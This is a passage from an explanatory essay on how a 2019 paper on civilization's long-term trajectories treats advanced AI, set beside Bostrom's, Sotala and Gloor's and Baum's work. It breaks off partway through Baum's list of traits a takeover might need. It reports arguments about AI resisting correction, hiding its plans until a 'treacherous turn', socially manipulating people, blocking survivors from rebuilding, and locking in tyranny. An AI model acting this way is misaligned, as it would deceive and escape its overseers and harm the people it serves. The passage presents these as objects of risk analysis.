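# Advanced AI in "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" (Baum, Salmela and co-authors, 2019)

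## The 2019 paper and its four kinds of future

*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum et al., 2019), a paper by fourteen researchers, considers what may become of human civilization over the next million, billion or even trillion years. It sorts the possibilities into four kinds: civilization stays roughly as it is, suffers a catastrophe, transforms itself through technology, or spreads into space. Advanced AI, meaning AI that surpasses humans in important respects with transformative consequences, is a small part of the paper, which treats it both as one of the technologies that could transform civilization and as a possible cause of catastrophe.

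Most research on human futures looks only a few decades ahead. "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" compares this to a drunk who searches for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them somewhere else. The authors want the far future to become a field of study, and their paper is a first survey of it. They draw on moral philosophy, archaeology, climatology, astrobiology and several other fields, but they built no model and gathered no new data. Their graphs of the far future are sketches, and they left one looking hand-drawn to show how tentative it is. They give no numerical probabilities for the four kinds of future.

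### Origin and authorship

The paper came out of a research programme on existential risk held in September and October 2017 at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Häggström and Rhodes (2019), in *Guest editorial*, take this definition from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, gives nearly the same one. According to Chalmers's *Researchers take a holistic approach to threats to humanity*, more than thirty visiting researchers were due to take part, and a workshop for about 80 people was planned for 7 and 8 September.

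Seth Baum, then executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, led the discussion behind the paper on 9 September, the day after those two public days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who hosted the programme and co-wrote the paper, announced its completion the following summer in *In the long run* (Häggström 2018) and credited Baum with starting the discussion. The paper appeared online in the journal *Foresight* on 11 February 2019, and then in a special issue dated 11 March with nine other papers from the programme.

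Markus Salmela is the ninth of the fourteen authors. The names after Baum are in alphabetical order, so his position does not show how much he contributed. The paper describes him as an independent researcher in Sweden, and the journal's page for it lists only a city for him, Umeå. The authors do not say who wrote which passage, and they state in a footnote that some of them disagree with the ethical view they use as their main illustration. The paper's statements on AI therefore cannot be read as Salmela's personal views.

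Seven of his co-authors also wrote separately for the special issue, according to the list of its papers kept by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Roman Yampolskiy, for example, wrote on what past AI failures may teach about future ones, and Häggström on the difficulty of predicting what goals a very capable AI would have. Salmela's name is only on the joint paper. Häggström has since gone much further than the joint paper does. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, he calls AI the single greatest risk factor for the rest of the 2020s. It would be a mistake to attribute that judgment to his thirteen co-authors on the 2019 paper.

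### Trajectories, and whose civilization they describe

A long-term trajectory is the path civilization takes over the whole period in which it could continue to exist. Baum and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a curve that plots an attribute of civilization, such as population, economic output or quality of life, against time from now into the far future. They leave the vertical axis unlabeled on most of their graphs to avoid committing to one measure.

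Two people can agree on every fact about a future and still draw different curves for it, because they value different things. Someone who cares about total welfare has more reason to track population size than someone who cares about average welfare. Including animals could change the sign of the curve. Baum, Salmela and co-authors cite an estimate that 68 billion animals were slaughtered for food in 2012, many of them after a life in factory farms, and think it plausible that the world's total welfare is below zero today if animal suffering counts.

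"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" counts a civilization as human if it traces back to the current human population. Such a civilization may be led by biological descendants or by beings that humans engineered, including non-biological ones such as robots. The definition is this broad because, over very long periods, our descendants will probably become another species through genetic drift alone, and people may engineer successors long before that.

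The choice is practical because it avoids having to ask repeatedly whether the civilization in question is still human. But it also means that "human civilization", in this sense, would continue if machines built by humans took over and ran a flourishing society after the last human had died. Its curve could even rise, though many readers would call the same event the end of humanity.

### The four kinds

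In a status quo trajectory, civilization stays broadly similar to how it is today. The paper's example is the United Nations projection of world population to 2100, which has a 95% range of roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion people. The low, middle and high paths could all count as status quo. Civilization may still change a good deal. For example, technology may advance while the environment deteriorates, as long as the two roughly offset each other and a present-day observer would still recognize the result.

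In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events cause significant harm to civilization. Extinction is the simplest case, because population, output and quality of life all drop to zero. The outcome is harder to project for a sub-extinction catastrophe, which some people survive. For example, a nuclear war could fill the atmosphere with particles that block sunlight, causing harvests to fail for years while some people survive on stored food. The authors think farming would probably return if it was lost, because survivors would remember it and could find seeds and books. They are much less confident about industry, because it has arisen independently only once, in Britain, perhaps through a lucky combination of circumstances, and the most accessible fossil fuels are already gone. In their sketch, lost industry is about as likely to return as not. If it didn't return, civilization might remain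 at the level of a farming society until some later disaster ended it.

Sotala (2018), in *New paper*, reproduced an extract from the 2019 paper's press release that describes catastrophe trajectories as those in which civilization "collapses". The 2019 paper's definition requires only significant harm, so it also covers many outcomes short of collapse.

In a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put civilization on a fundamentally different course. One candidate is atomically precise manufacturing, the still undeveloped ability to assemble materials with atomic precision. It could make clean energy and many other goods abundant, but also weapons. The other technologies Baum and colleagues discuss are biotechnology and AI, including superintelligence, which is AI with much greater intellectual capacity than humans have. Two terms that they do not use, but that are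 useful here, come from the wider debate. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including work against misalignment.

In the astronomical trajectory, civilization expands beyond Earth into the reachable parts of the cosmos. A Mars base that depends on supplies from Earth would hardly alter the long-term trajectory, since it would die when civilization on Earth did. Colonies that can support themselves and send out further colonies could alter it much more. Baum, Salmela and co-authors cite an estimate that 22% of Sun-like stars have Earth-like planets, which would give the galaxy billions or tens of billions of places to settle.

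One future can belong to several of these kinds. Atomically precise manufacturing might make spaceships cheap, so a technological transformation could lead to astronomical expansion. An engineered pathogen that killed most people would be both a technological breakthrough and a catastrophe. The survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild and eventually expand into space.

The categories overlap because "status quo" and "catastrophe" describe what happens to the curve, while "technological transformation" describes a cause. In a status quo future the curve carries on much as before, and in a catastrophe it falls. After a technological transformation it can go either way. Baum, Salmela and co-authors are a little inconsistent about this. In their introduction they present technological transformation as a way for civilization to expand, but later they write that the change can be good or bad.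 The later statement fits the rest of the paper better. On that reading, calling a future with advanced AI a "technological transformation" leaves open whether that future is good.

### Why the status quo is unlikely to last

The paper's main empirical finding is that, over the long term, civilization will probably either end in catastrophe or expand dramatically rather than stay as it is.

The strongest reason to expect the status quo to end is astronomical. In a few hundred million to a few billion years, the Sun will have grown too warm and large for anyone to live on Earth, and a civilization that has not left by then will end. Baum, Salmela and their co-authors doubt that the status quo would last even that long, because major extinction events have been frequent enough in Earth's history to make another billion years without one unlikely. They add that agriculture and industry have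 each changed the course of civilization, and that the present pace of technological and social change makes another major transformation likely "relatively soon".

These arguments apply to very different timescales. The one about the Sun shows that the status quo will end in the distant future, but it has no bearing on the next million years. Only the point about the present pace of change suggests that the status quo might end soon, and the authors give it a single sentence. The finding is therefore little help in judging whether AI will transform civilization this century.

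The result also depends partly on how "status quo" is defined. Baum and his co-authors admit that the idea is fuzzy, since ordinary trends that compound over centuries produce a world very unlike ours. They count a future as status quo only if there is no radical change in the state of civilization or in its underlying trends, a condition that is hard to meet over a million years. If steady growth counted as status quo however far it went, the status quo would nominally last longer.

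The authors consider how they might be wrong. Civilization may be more resilient than they think, and radical technology and space travel may prove elusive. They reply that the opposite error is at least as easy to make, because we judge our civilization's durability from inside it, at a time when it dominates the planet, and that may make it look sturdier than it is. The reply is fair, but it shows only that they could be wrong in either direction. They conclude, with suitable modesty, that they cannot rule out a lasting status quo but find the other trajectories more likely.

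### Five candidate priorities

Whether any of this should affect what people do now depends on ethics. "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" illustrates this with time-neutral total utilitarianism, the view that all welfare counts equally, whoever has it and whenever it occurs, and that the total should be as large as possible. On this view the far future matters enormously, because most of the welfare that will ever exist could occur then.

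Baum and colleagues stress that they chose the utilitarian view for illustration and do not endorse it. Their disagreement with one another fits Sandberg's (2017) account of the Gothenburg programme he led, in which participants challenged the "maximiser" assumptions behind some of the case for reducing existential risk and took an interest in "modest futures" as well as grand ones. Outside the programme, Cremer and Kemp (2024) similarly object in *Democratising Risk* that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of vast amounts of value, on ethical assumptions that most people do not share. Baum and colleagues avoid part of this objection by leaving the choice of ethical theory open, but utilitarianism is the only theory from which they derive practical priorities, so those priorities are conditional on it.

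They list five claims about what present decisions should put first, each with circumstances in which it could hold:

- **A. Prevent human extinction**, because extinction would mean the loss of all future generations. This could hold if humanity faces threats of extinction and nothing else could change the long-term trajectory.
- **B. Prevent major catastrophes that would permanently end advanced civilization.** This could hold if such catastrophes are a real danger and would lower the long-term trajectory even though people survived.
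- **C. Hasten technological breakthroughs and make sure they improve welfare.** This could hold if the breakthroughs can come before a catastrophe does.
- **D. Hasten space colonization and make sure it improves welfare.** This could hold if colonization can come before both a catastrophe and a technological breakthrough.
- **E. Improve welfare in the near term.** This could hold if present actions make no difference to the long-term trajectory, or if nobody understands their effects well enough to be guided by them.

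Baum, Salmela and their co-authors observe that most people and institutions act on E without having thought about long-term trajectories at all. Earlier writers on these trajectories mostly favoured A (such as the philosopher Derek Parfit and the astronomer Carl Sagan) or B (such as Bostrom in 2013). None of the five claims mentions AI. AI safety could come under A, B or C, depending on whether one expects misaligned AI to kill everyone, to leave survivors in a ruined world, or to spoil a breakthrough that might have gone well.

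Baum, Salmela and their co-authors reject E, but they answer only one of the two reasons given for it. When they return to the list at the end of the paper, they keep the first reason, that the long-term trajectory will be the same whatever people do now, and drop the second, that we don't understand the effects of our actions. They reply that they see many opportunities to influence catastrophic risks, transformative technologies and space colonization. Someone could accept that all these opportunities exist and still doubt that anybody can tell which actions would make things better or worse a million years from now.

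## What the paper says about advanced AI

Baum and colleagues give AI its own five-sentence section, as the last of their three example technologies, after atomically precise manufacturing and biotechnology. They write that the AI of the time was driving advances in transport, medicine, finance and the military, but was modest compared with what some people expected later. Depending on its design, future AI could solve many of civilization's problems, create huge new opportunities or cause mass destruction.

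Baum, Salmela and their co-authors give no date or probability for any of this. They mention forecasts of transformative AI that extrapolate Moore's law, the long-running growth in computer hardware performance, but only as an example of how a continued trend can end in radical change. They also don't explain how an AI would become misaligned, though works they cite, such as Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, do.

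### Intelligence, power and the other technologies

The five sentences distinguish between AI that is superintelligent and AI that is "superpowerful", meaning that it has much greater capacity than humans to change the world. An AI could be either or both. Baum and colleagues don't elaborate, but a system that is more intelligent than every scientist would have little power of its own if it only answered questions from a few of them. A much less intelligent system might have a great deal of power if governments had put it in charge of their electricity grids and weapons.

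Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put much more emphasis on this gap between intelligence and power. They argue that excelling at mathematics or software gives a system little influence by itself. Its influence also depends on what it has access to, how freely it can act and for how long. The disasters in the 2019 paper all require this kind of power, and intelligence matters mainly as a way of getting it.

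The three technologies could also speed one another up. Nanotechnology might transform the production of biotechnology and so bring it into mass use. Biotechnology might help researchers build detailed brain emulations, computer simulations of human beings that Baum and his co-authors count as a form of AI. AI could help develop the other two. AI and biotechnology also overlap in mind uploading, the transfer of human minds into digital computers, which would make a radically different civilization possible. Baum and his co-authors do not draw this conclusion, but it may be hard to say which technology caused a given outcome. For example, if an AI designed a deadly pathogen, the resulting disaster would be both an AI disaster and a biotechnology disaster.

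### The good outcomes

The paper's hopeful passages are about transformative technologies in general. Baum and colleagues write that these could reduce or end poverty, disease and environmental damage, and they call the result "excellent versions of status quo trajectories". The label is a little odd, since it groups the end of poverty with a world that carries on much as before.

Other gains would go well beyond the status quo. Uploaded minds might experience what feels like thousands of years in a few calendar years. If those years were good, total welfare on Earth could rise enormously. A footnote adds that thousands of years of misery would be a massive loss.

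Baum, Salmela and their co-authors also raise a possibility they describe as perhaps even more controversial, that technology might "outright replace humanity with something superior". They give it one sentence, without saying what the replacement would be or what would happen to the people alive at the time. Since they expect it to raise the total value on Earth, "superior" presumably means that the successors would have more welfare, or better lives, than we do. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records four speakers who support a milder idea. They argue that biological humans are too fragile for interstellar travel and that machines could carry the human legacy beyond Earth.

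Even a superior successor would face limits if it stayed on Earth, because the planet has finite matter and sunlight and will become uninhabitable at about the same time whoever lives on it. Technological transformation could therefore raise the long-term trajectory a great deal without lengthening it much. A civilization would have to settle space to last longer, and AI might help with this because colonies of AIs or uploaded minds might not need a breathable atmosphere.

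### From AI out of control to a ruined civilization

The paper's argument about technological catastrophe runs as follows:

1. AI could get out of control and harm people.
2. Catastrophes from transformative technologies could be considerably more severe than those from nature or ordinary technology.
3. They are therefore more likely to cause extinction, or the loss of agriculture, industry or both.
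4. For a catastrophe of a given severity, however, civilization's later path is likely to be broadly similar whatever the cause.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about greater severity, which has little support in the case of AI. Baum and colleagues say that nanotechnology could enable larger wars and biotechnology more severe pathogens, both of which are worse versions of familiar dangers. For AI, they say only that highly capable systems could produce uncontrollable disasters. Earlier, they list runaway AI as an extinction risk, but they don't place it in either group when they separate events that would probably kill everyone at once from events with a less certain outcome. They are also persuaded by an earlier study's conclusion that a series of catastrophes would rarely cause human extinction without one decisive event.

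In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes a more detailed attempt to determine whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. His team of three found that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would most likely leave survivors, and that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. But a combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone if the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of unusually potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

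This gives the 2019 argument some of the support it lacks, since an AI might push familiar dangers past the point where they would otherwise stop. But it supports only a narrow version of the argument, because Vermeer thinks none of these extinctions could happen by accident and each would be immensely hard to bring about. On his analysis, an AI that merely got out of control and did a lot of damage would leave people alive.

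### Does the cause of a catastrophe matter?

In the paper's model of recovery, those survivors first need food and water, and then enough healthy people living close enough together to have children. Estimates of the smallest population that can sustain itself range from 150 to 40,000, so Vermeer's 800,000 survivors would be plenty if they were not too scattered.

Baum and colleagues expect farming to return if it is lost, though this might happen quickly or only much later, when the climate allowed. Over the past million years, warm periods have occurred roughly every 100,000 years and lasted about 15,000 years. As a rough first guess, they assume that one in three of these periods is suitable for developing agriculture. They think the return of industry is much less certain. It requires a food surplus and might have only a few thousand years to develop before the next cold period. Survivors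 could use hydropower and take metal from ruined cities. Even so, Baum and colleagues tentatively expect any civilization that recovers to be smaller than the one before, mainly because of the lost fossil fuels.

Whether the cause of a catastrophe would change any of this depends on what "severity" means, and the paper does not define it. If severity means the number of deaths, the paper's own examples count against the claim that the cause makes no difference. A pandemic leaves buildings and machines standing, while a nuclear war destroys cities and may block sunlight for years. Survivors might also blame industry for the disaster and reject it, which is more likely after some disasters than others. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that two catastrophes with comparable losses can lead to very different futures if only one leaves people with the knowledge and organization to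 rebuild. If severity covers everything that affects recovery, the claim is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

A reading in between is better. The paper's diagram of catastrophes sorts survivors by whether they still have agriculture and industry. Societies that have lost industry face the same depleted oil fields and the same cycle of cold and warm periods, whatever destroyed their factories. On this reading, the claim is informative and seems broadly right, as long as the cause of the disaster is no longer active.

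### If the AI is still there

Baum and colleagues do not discuss a hostile AI that remains active after a catastrophe, so we can only infer what their model implies for this case. After most of the disasters they describe, conditions gradually improve as the dust settles, farmland recovers and the climate cools. An AI that was still active could instead make conditions worse. It might take the rivers and scrap metal that survivors needed for new industry, or stop them from rebuilding because a rebuilt civilization could interfere with its goals.

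A formula from Sienicki and Sienicki shows where the difference lies. They write the probability of a permanent disaster that comes about through a catastrophe as

p(catastrophe) × (1 − Q),

where Q is the probability that, once the catastrophe has happened, humanity still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of control over its future. The 2019 claim amounts to saying that Q depends on how severe the catastrophe was and not on its cause. An AI that stays active can lower Q even if the immediate losses are exactly the same. It could also leave survivors numerous and well fed but with no say in their future, and a graph of population would then show a full recovery.

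What survivors of an AI disaster would face depends largely on whether the AI can keep itself running. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to exterminate humanity: the goal of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without people. It would need the last because it would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. An AI that depended on human power stations and chip factories would fail when they did, leaving survivors in much the same position as after any other disaster. But they would still face an AI that could maintain its own hardware. Baum and colleagues come close to this point in a footnote, where they say that automated technology might keep an economy running after human extinction, but that the technology of the time was not automated enough. The claim that causes matter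 little therefore holds for disasters in which the AI fails along with human infrastructure, but probably not for those most feared by people who worry about misaligned AI.

If an AI killed everyone and built its own society, that could count as extinction or as a continuation of "human civilization", and the paper again does not say which. Its definition requires only that a civilization trace back to today's humans, so it would include even this society, whether or not anyone agreed to the handover or the machines shared any human values. One could reply that an AI that only manufactures one product is not a civilization, and the dictionary definitions the paper cites, which emphasize cultural and social development, would support that. A large society of AIs with its own institutions would be harder to exclude.

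Yet Baum and colleagues also treat human extinction as a drop to zero, so the replacement of humans by machines could fit two opposite curves. Sienicki and Sienicki, who cite the 2019 paper on this point, observe that anyone who lets successors carry on humanity's prospects must first define continuity. Baum and colleagues define it by ancestry alone, which is too weak to distinguish machines that inherit civilization from machines that kill humanity and take over. A total utilitarian would care little whether the outcome counted as continuity and would focus on the machines' welfare, which would be zero if they had no experiences. Someone who cares mainly about the people now alive would call their extinction a catastrophe however well the machines lived.

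### Futures worse than nothing

The authors allow one exception to their claim that causes matter little. Quality of life, unlike population, can fall below zero. They call a person's experience negative when, all else equal, the person would rather be unconscious, as when a patient accepts an anesthetic. In a negative-value trajectory, experience is negative in total, so the curve runs below the axis. On a utilitarian view, such a future is worse than extinction.

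Baum and colleagues think that human experience today is decidedly positive in total, and that it would stay positive in a wide range of status quo futures because people adapt even to bleak conditions. Their evidence is a study of people in the slums of Calcutta. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, are more careful with the same study, pointing out that it mainly measured life satisfaction, which differs from how often people feel bad.

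Transformative technology could overcome this resilience in several ways. A small group that controlled it might pursue its own benefit at everyone else's expense, for example through mass enslavement. Autonomous technology might gain control and inflict massive harm. Or an AI built to improve people's experience might make it worse, because human psychology has subtleties that are hard to explain to a machine. In each case, whoever or whatever causes the harm remains in power afterwards, a possibility that the paper's model of recovery leaves out.

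"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" cites a chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, for the AI that misreads human welfare. The chapter supports this example only in part, because it shows how an AI could destroy what we value rather than how it could create a future full of misery. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine giving a very powerful machine a simple moral goal. If told to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever. If told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people so that all they want is to lie on the ground, and if told to minimize suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. Most people would hate these outcomes, but nobody in them would rather be unconscious.

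Sotala and Gloor make the stronger case that advanced AI could cause misery, and Sotala also co-wrote the 2019 paper. They define a suffering risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, later sorted these risks by origin into side effects of pursuing some large goal, deliberate harm, and natural processes. An AI that misunderstands human welfare would fall under side effects, and a sadistic ruler would fall under deliberate harm.

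Sotala and Gloor describe three ways in which a superintelligence could cause suffering on this scale. It might build vast numbers of worker programs that feel pain, if pain turned out to be an efficient way to steer their behavior. It might run simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious, and mistreat or delete them. Or it might have almost the right values, with one serious flaw. To show how values can go wrong, they note that some people in Victorian London opposed anesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams.

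Many of the victims in these scenarios would be artificial minds, whereas the 2019 paper's passage on negative value is about human experience. Also, if a small fraction of an enormous population suffered terribly while the rest lived well, Sotala and Gloor would count that as an astronomical suffering outcome, but the long-term trajectory would still be positive in total.

Sotala and Gloor also think that a superintelligence could prevent such futures. Competition might produce suffering that nobody intended, for instance if anxious minds proved more productive than happy ones. A superintelligence with no rivals could stop this if its values led it to. They also report some grounds for optimism. People who cause suffering are mostly looking for the easiest way to get what they want, so better technology may remove the reason for it, as meat grown from cells could do for factory farming.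 They nonetheless conclude that suffering risks are about as probable as extinction risks. They estimate neither probability, and listing ways that such suffering could happen does not show how likely it is.

Sotala and Gloor argue that ordinary work on aligning AI with human values should make a future of vast suffering less likely, since hardly anyone wants one. But an AI with nearly the right values could cause more suffering than one whose goals had nothing to do with humans. They therefore also recommend safeguards in case alignment fails, such as a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main one does not pass certain safety checks. They also discuss a proposal never to give an AI a complete description of what humans value, so that no small error could make it produce the opposite.

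## How Bostrom and Baum judge the danger from AI

Baum, Salmela and their co-authors warn that AI could get out of control, but they don't explain why it would. The best-known explanation comes from Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford until it closed in 2024. He and Baum both care about the whole future of civilization, but Bostrom asks what a superintelligence would do if somebody built one, while Baum asks whether existing systems could do the same.

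### What counts as losing the future

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, people live on but never develop into the far more capable beings he calls posthuman. A shriek is a posthuman future that achieves only a very small part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, the things we value slowly disappear.

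In Bostrom's terms, AI could cause a bang or a shriek. In his example of a bang, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A shriek could follow if a superintelligence took over and carried out faulty goals, or if a small group used the first superintelligence to impose its values on everyone else. Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, behind nanotechnology misuse, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation we may be living in. He thought it misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, but gave no figure for AI alone. He also wanted superintelligence developed early, because it could help with the other dangers.

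His 2013 paper on existential risk replaced these categories with four classes built around technological maturity, the point at which a civilization has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible. They fit the 2019 trajectories fairly well:

| Bostrom's class (2013) | What happens | Closest trajectory in the 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Catastrophe, with the curve falling to zero |
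| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Catastrophe without full recovery, or an endless status quo |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismal form that nobody can repair | Technological transformation that goes badly, including negative-value trajectories |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them | Technological transformation or astronomical expansion, then a crash |

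The two schemes differ on whether a status quo that never ends would be a disaster. Bostrom says it would, even if the people living in it are content. Baum and colleagues think such a future is unlikely, and they do not call it a disaster.

Bostrom and Baum also differ over an AI that kills everyone and builds its own society. Under the 2019 paper's definition, that society would still be "human civilization" because it descends from humanity. Under Bostrom's definition, a machine society with nothing of value in it would be a catastrophe even if it filled the galaxy. Bostrom's definition seems better here, though applying it requires a view about which futures are desirable.

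Bostrom based a rule he calls maxipok on the size of the possible loss: maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any that avoids existential disaster. He thought this aim should dominate when people act out of concern for humanity as a whole. But in 2002 he called it a rule of thumb "at best", since people have other moral aims too.

### Why a superintelligence might resist correction

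Bostrom's AI disaster of 2002 starts with a programming mistake. He later argued that such a mistake could be very hard to undo. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) sets out two theses about intelligence and motivation, and a reconstruction on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) adds a third, about the advantage of being first. Together they give the central argument of *Superintelligence* (2014):

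1. Intelligence and final goals are largely independent. More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal, so a system does not become kind by becoming clever. This is the orthogonality thesis.
2. Agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. A machine that computes digits of pi and a machine that runs a hospital would both do better if they stayed switched on, kept their present goals, grew more intelligent and acquired more resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
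3. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to get its way against everyone else.
4. If its goal leaves out something that people need, it would therefore have a reason to take the resources they live on, and the power to do so.

Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is the default outcome, the one to expect unless people find a way to prevent it.

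The second thesis also explains why a superintelligence might resist correction. If its makers change its goal, the original goal will probably go unfulfilled, so a system that is still weak has a reason to hide what it intends. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to please the project's sponsor, and which concludes that the surest way is to turn the sponsor into a grinning idiot. It may hide this plan until it is strong enough to overcome any resistance. He uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when it stops pretending. If he is right, good behavior during testing is weak evidence that a system will behave well later.

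This gives a reason why control would be lost and why an AI would keep survivors from rebuilding, neither of which the 2019 paper explains.

The two theses about motivation are more secure than the conclusion Bostrom draws from them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study agents whose desires are picked at random. He found that rationality biases such agents toward some kinds of choice, including keeping their current desires, but that this supports Bostrom's conclusion only weakly. The argument also depends on a premise about power, which Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, states as the claim that an early superintelligence could gain control of any resource on Earth, including humans. In the 2019 paper's terms, the AI must be superpowerful as well as superintelligent, and the two theses don't establish that it would be.

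### Does the definition assume a utopia?

Cremer and Kemp argue that Bostrom's definition of existential risk assumes a techno-utopian ideal, that humanity should develop technology to its limits and fill space with valuable lives. Bostrom's texts largely support this reading. His 2002 paper lists "technological arrest" as a "crunch", one of his types of existential disaster, even if it happens only because the technology proves too difficult. By that definition, a society that lived well for a million years but never became posthuman would have suffered an existential disaster, though many people would call it a success.

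Bostrom has a decent reply. He admitted in 2002 that nobody can identify a shriek without knowing what is desirable, but added that some scenarios would count as shrieks on most reasonable interpretations of "desirable". In the 2013 paper he also argued, on grounds that don't require transhumanism, that because we may be badly confused about what is valuable, we should protect humanity's ability to find out and to act on what it learns.

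The reply is strongest for AI. Being killed or permanently ruled by a misaligned AI would be terrible on almost any ethical view, including one that cares only about people now alive. Cremer and Kemp's objection is a much stronger argument against treating permanent stagnation as a class of disaster. The objection also affects how much people should give up to reduce the risk from AI. Someone who counts trillions of possible future lives will accept much larger sacrifices than someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive, even if both agree about the danger.

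### Are smaller improvements worth as much?

The essay *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, attacks maxipok from the other side. Its authors accept that the far future matters enormously but deny that avoiding existential catastrophe is the only good way to improve it. They split the value of an action, compared with doing nothing useful, into two parts:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

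P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x stands for the action and b for the baseline. The part before the plus sign comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the rest comes from making the future better or worse if humanity survives.

Their example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would lock in authoritarian control, lowering the value of the future by 5%. If the future without this government is worth 100 points, the government would add 1 point through safety and take away 5 by making the future worse, but someone following maxipok would still choose it.

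The example would matter little if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom once offered something like this defense, suggesting that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the optimal path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives good reasons to doubt it. A permanent dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide up space, with some of it used excellently and the rest poorly. The future's value could then fall almost anywhere between worthless and the best possible.

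AI is central to this argument because it could make such differences last. Human institutions decay as people die and change their minds, but an AI that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare its goals with the stored originals. A dictator might use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and in those twenty acquire an AI that made the regime permanent. According to the essay, some lock-in of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction.

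Maxipok is still defensible as a rule of thumb, which is how Bostrom first proposed it. The worst lock-ins, such as a permanent AI-backed tyranny, already count as what he calls flawed realizations, a type of existential catastrophe, so preventing them reduces existential risk. It is also easier to know that extinction would be bad than to know that a given voting rule will make the next million years 5% better, a figure the world-government example just assumes. But maxipok fails as a principle that excludes everything else, because in the 2019 paper's account a long-term trajectory can run somewhat higher or lower without dropping to zero.

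*Beyond Existential Risk* points out a problem with the view that all effects short of extinction eventually fade. If only the survival of human-originating civilization counted, the far future would give no reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI that killed every human could carry that civilization on. Anyone who uses the 2019 paper's definition of human civilization to decide what is worth saving faces the same problem.

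### Extinction and catastrophes with survivors

Baum came to AI from studying what happens after disasters. In *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe* (2013), he and Timothy Maher argued that research had concentrated on preventing catastrophes and neglected the survivors, who might live in small, isolated communities and have to rebuild without trade. They argued that the benefit of successful rebuilding could be astronomical.

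In "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" (2019), Baum and colleagues tentatively conclude that extinction risks may not be categorically more important than large sub-extinction risks. Extinction risks would be categorically more important only if a sub-extinction catastrophe left civilization's long-term trajectory unaffected. They think that unlikely, because survivors might never regain industry, and even a successful recovery would probably delay space colonization.

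In the paper's sketch, civilization is about as likely as not to regain industry after losing it. If failing to regain it would forfeit nearly all of the future's value, a rough calculation, which is not in the paper, makes preventing a catastrophe that destroys industry about half as valuable as preventing extinction. Preventing that catastrophe would be the better choice whenever the same effort reduced its probability by more than twice as much as it would reduce the probability of extinction.

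The point about delay is weaker. In the paper's sketches, a civilization that starts growing late stays smaller in the long term unless growth stops at a fixed size limit, and Baum and co-authors expect the settled core of a spacefaring civilization to reach such a limit. The case for B therefore depends mostly on failed recovery.

Bostrom agrees in principle, since his definition includes permanent collapse. But in 2002 he judged a crunch much less probable than a bang and advised against giving it a dominant role. He and Baum disagree mainly about how likely survivors are to recover.

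This disagreement matters less for AI. The 2019 finding still applies to a disaster in which the AI fails. But if a hostile AI stayed in control, food stocks and refuges would help little, and whether humans could regain control would matter more than whether some survived. Baum's later work fits this reading. He calls takeover catastrophe probably irreversible and says the differences between definitions of catastrophe are unimportant for his purposes.

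### Baum's test for a takeover

That later work is *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, which the journal *Risk Analysis* published online in 2024 and in print in 2025. Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in response to users. Baum considers two kinds of takeover. A single system might quickly become far more capable than its rivals and seize control, as in Bostrom's argument. Or people might gradually hand the economy to many connected systems until those systems could operate without people.

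He then lists seven characteristics that a takeover might require:

1. Intelligence amplification: the AI can increase its own cognitive abilities.
2. Strategizing: it can plan toward distant goals against intelligent opposition.
3. Social manipulation: it can get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not.
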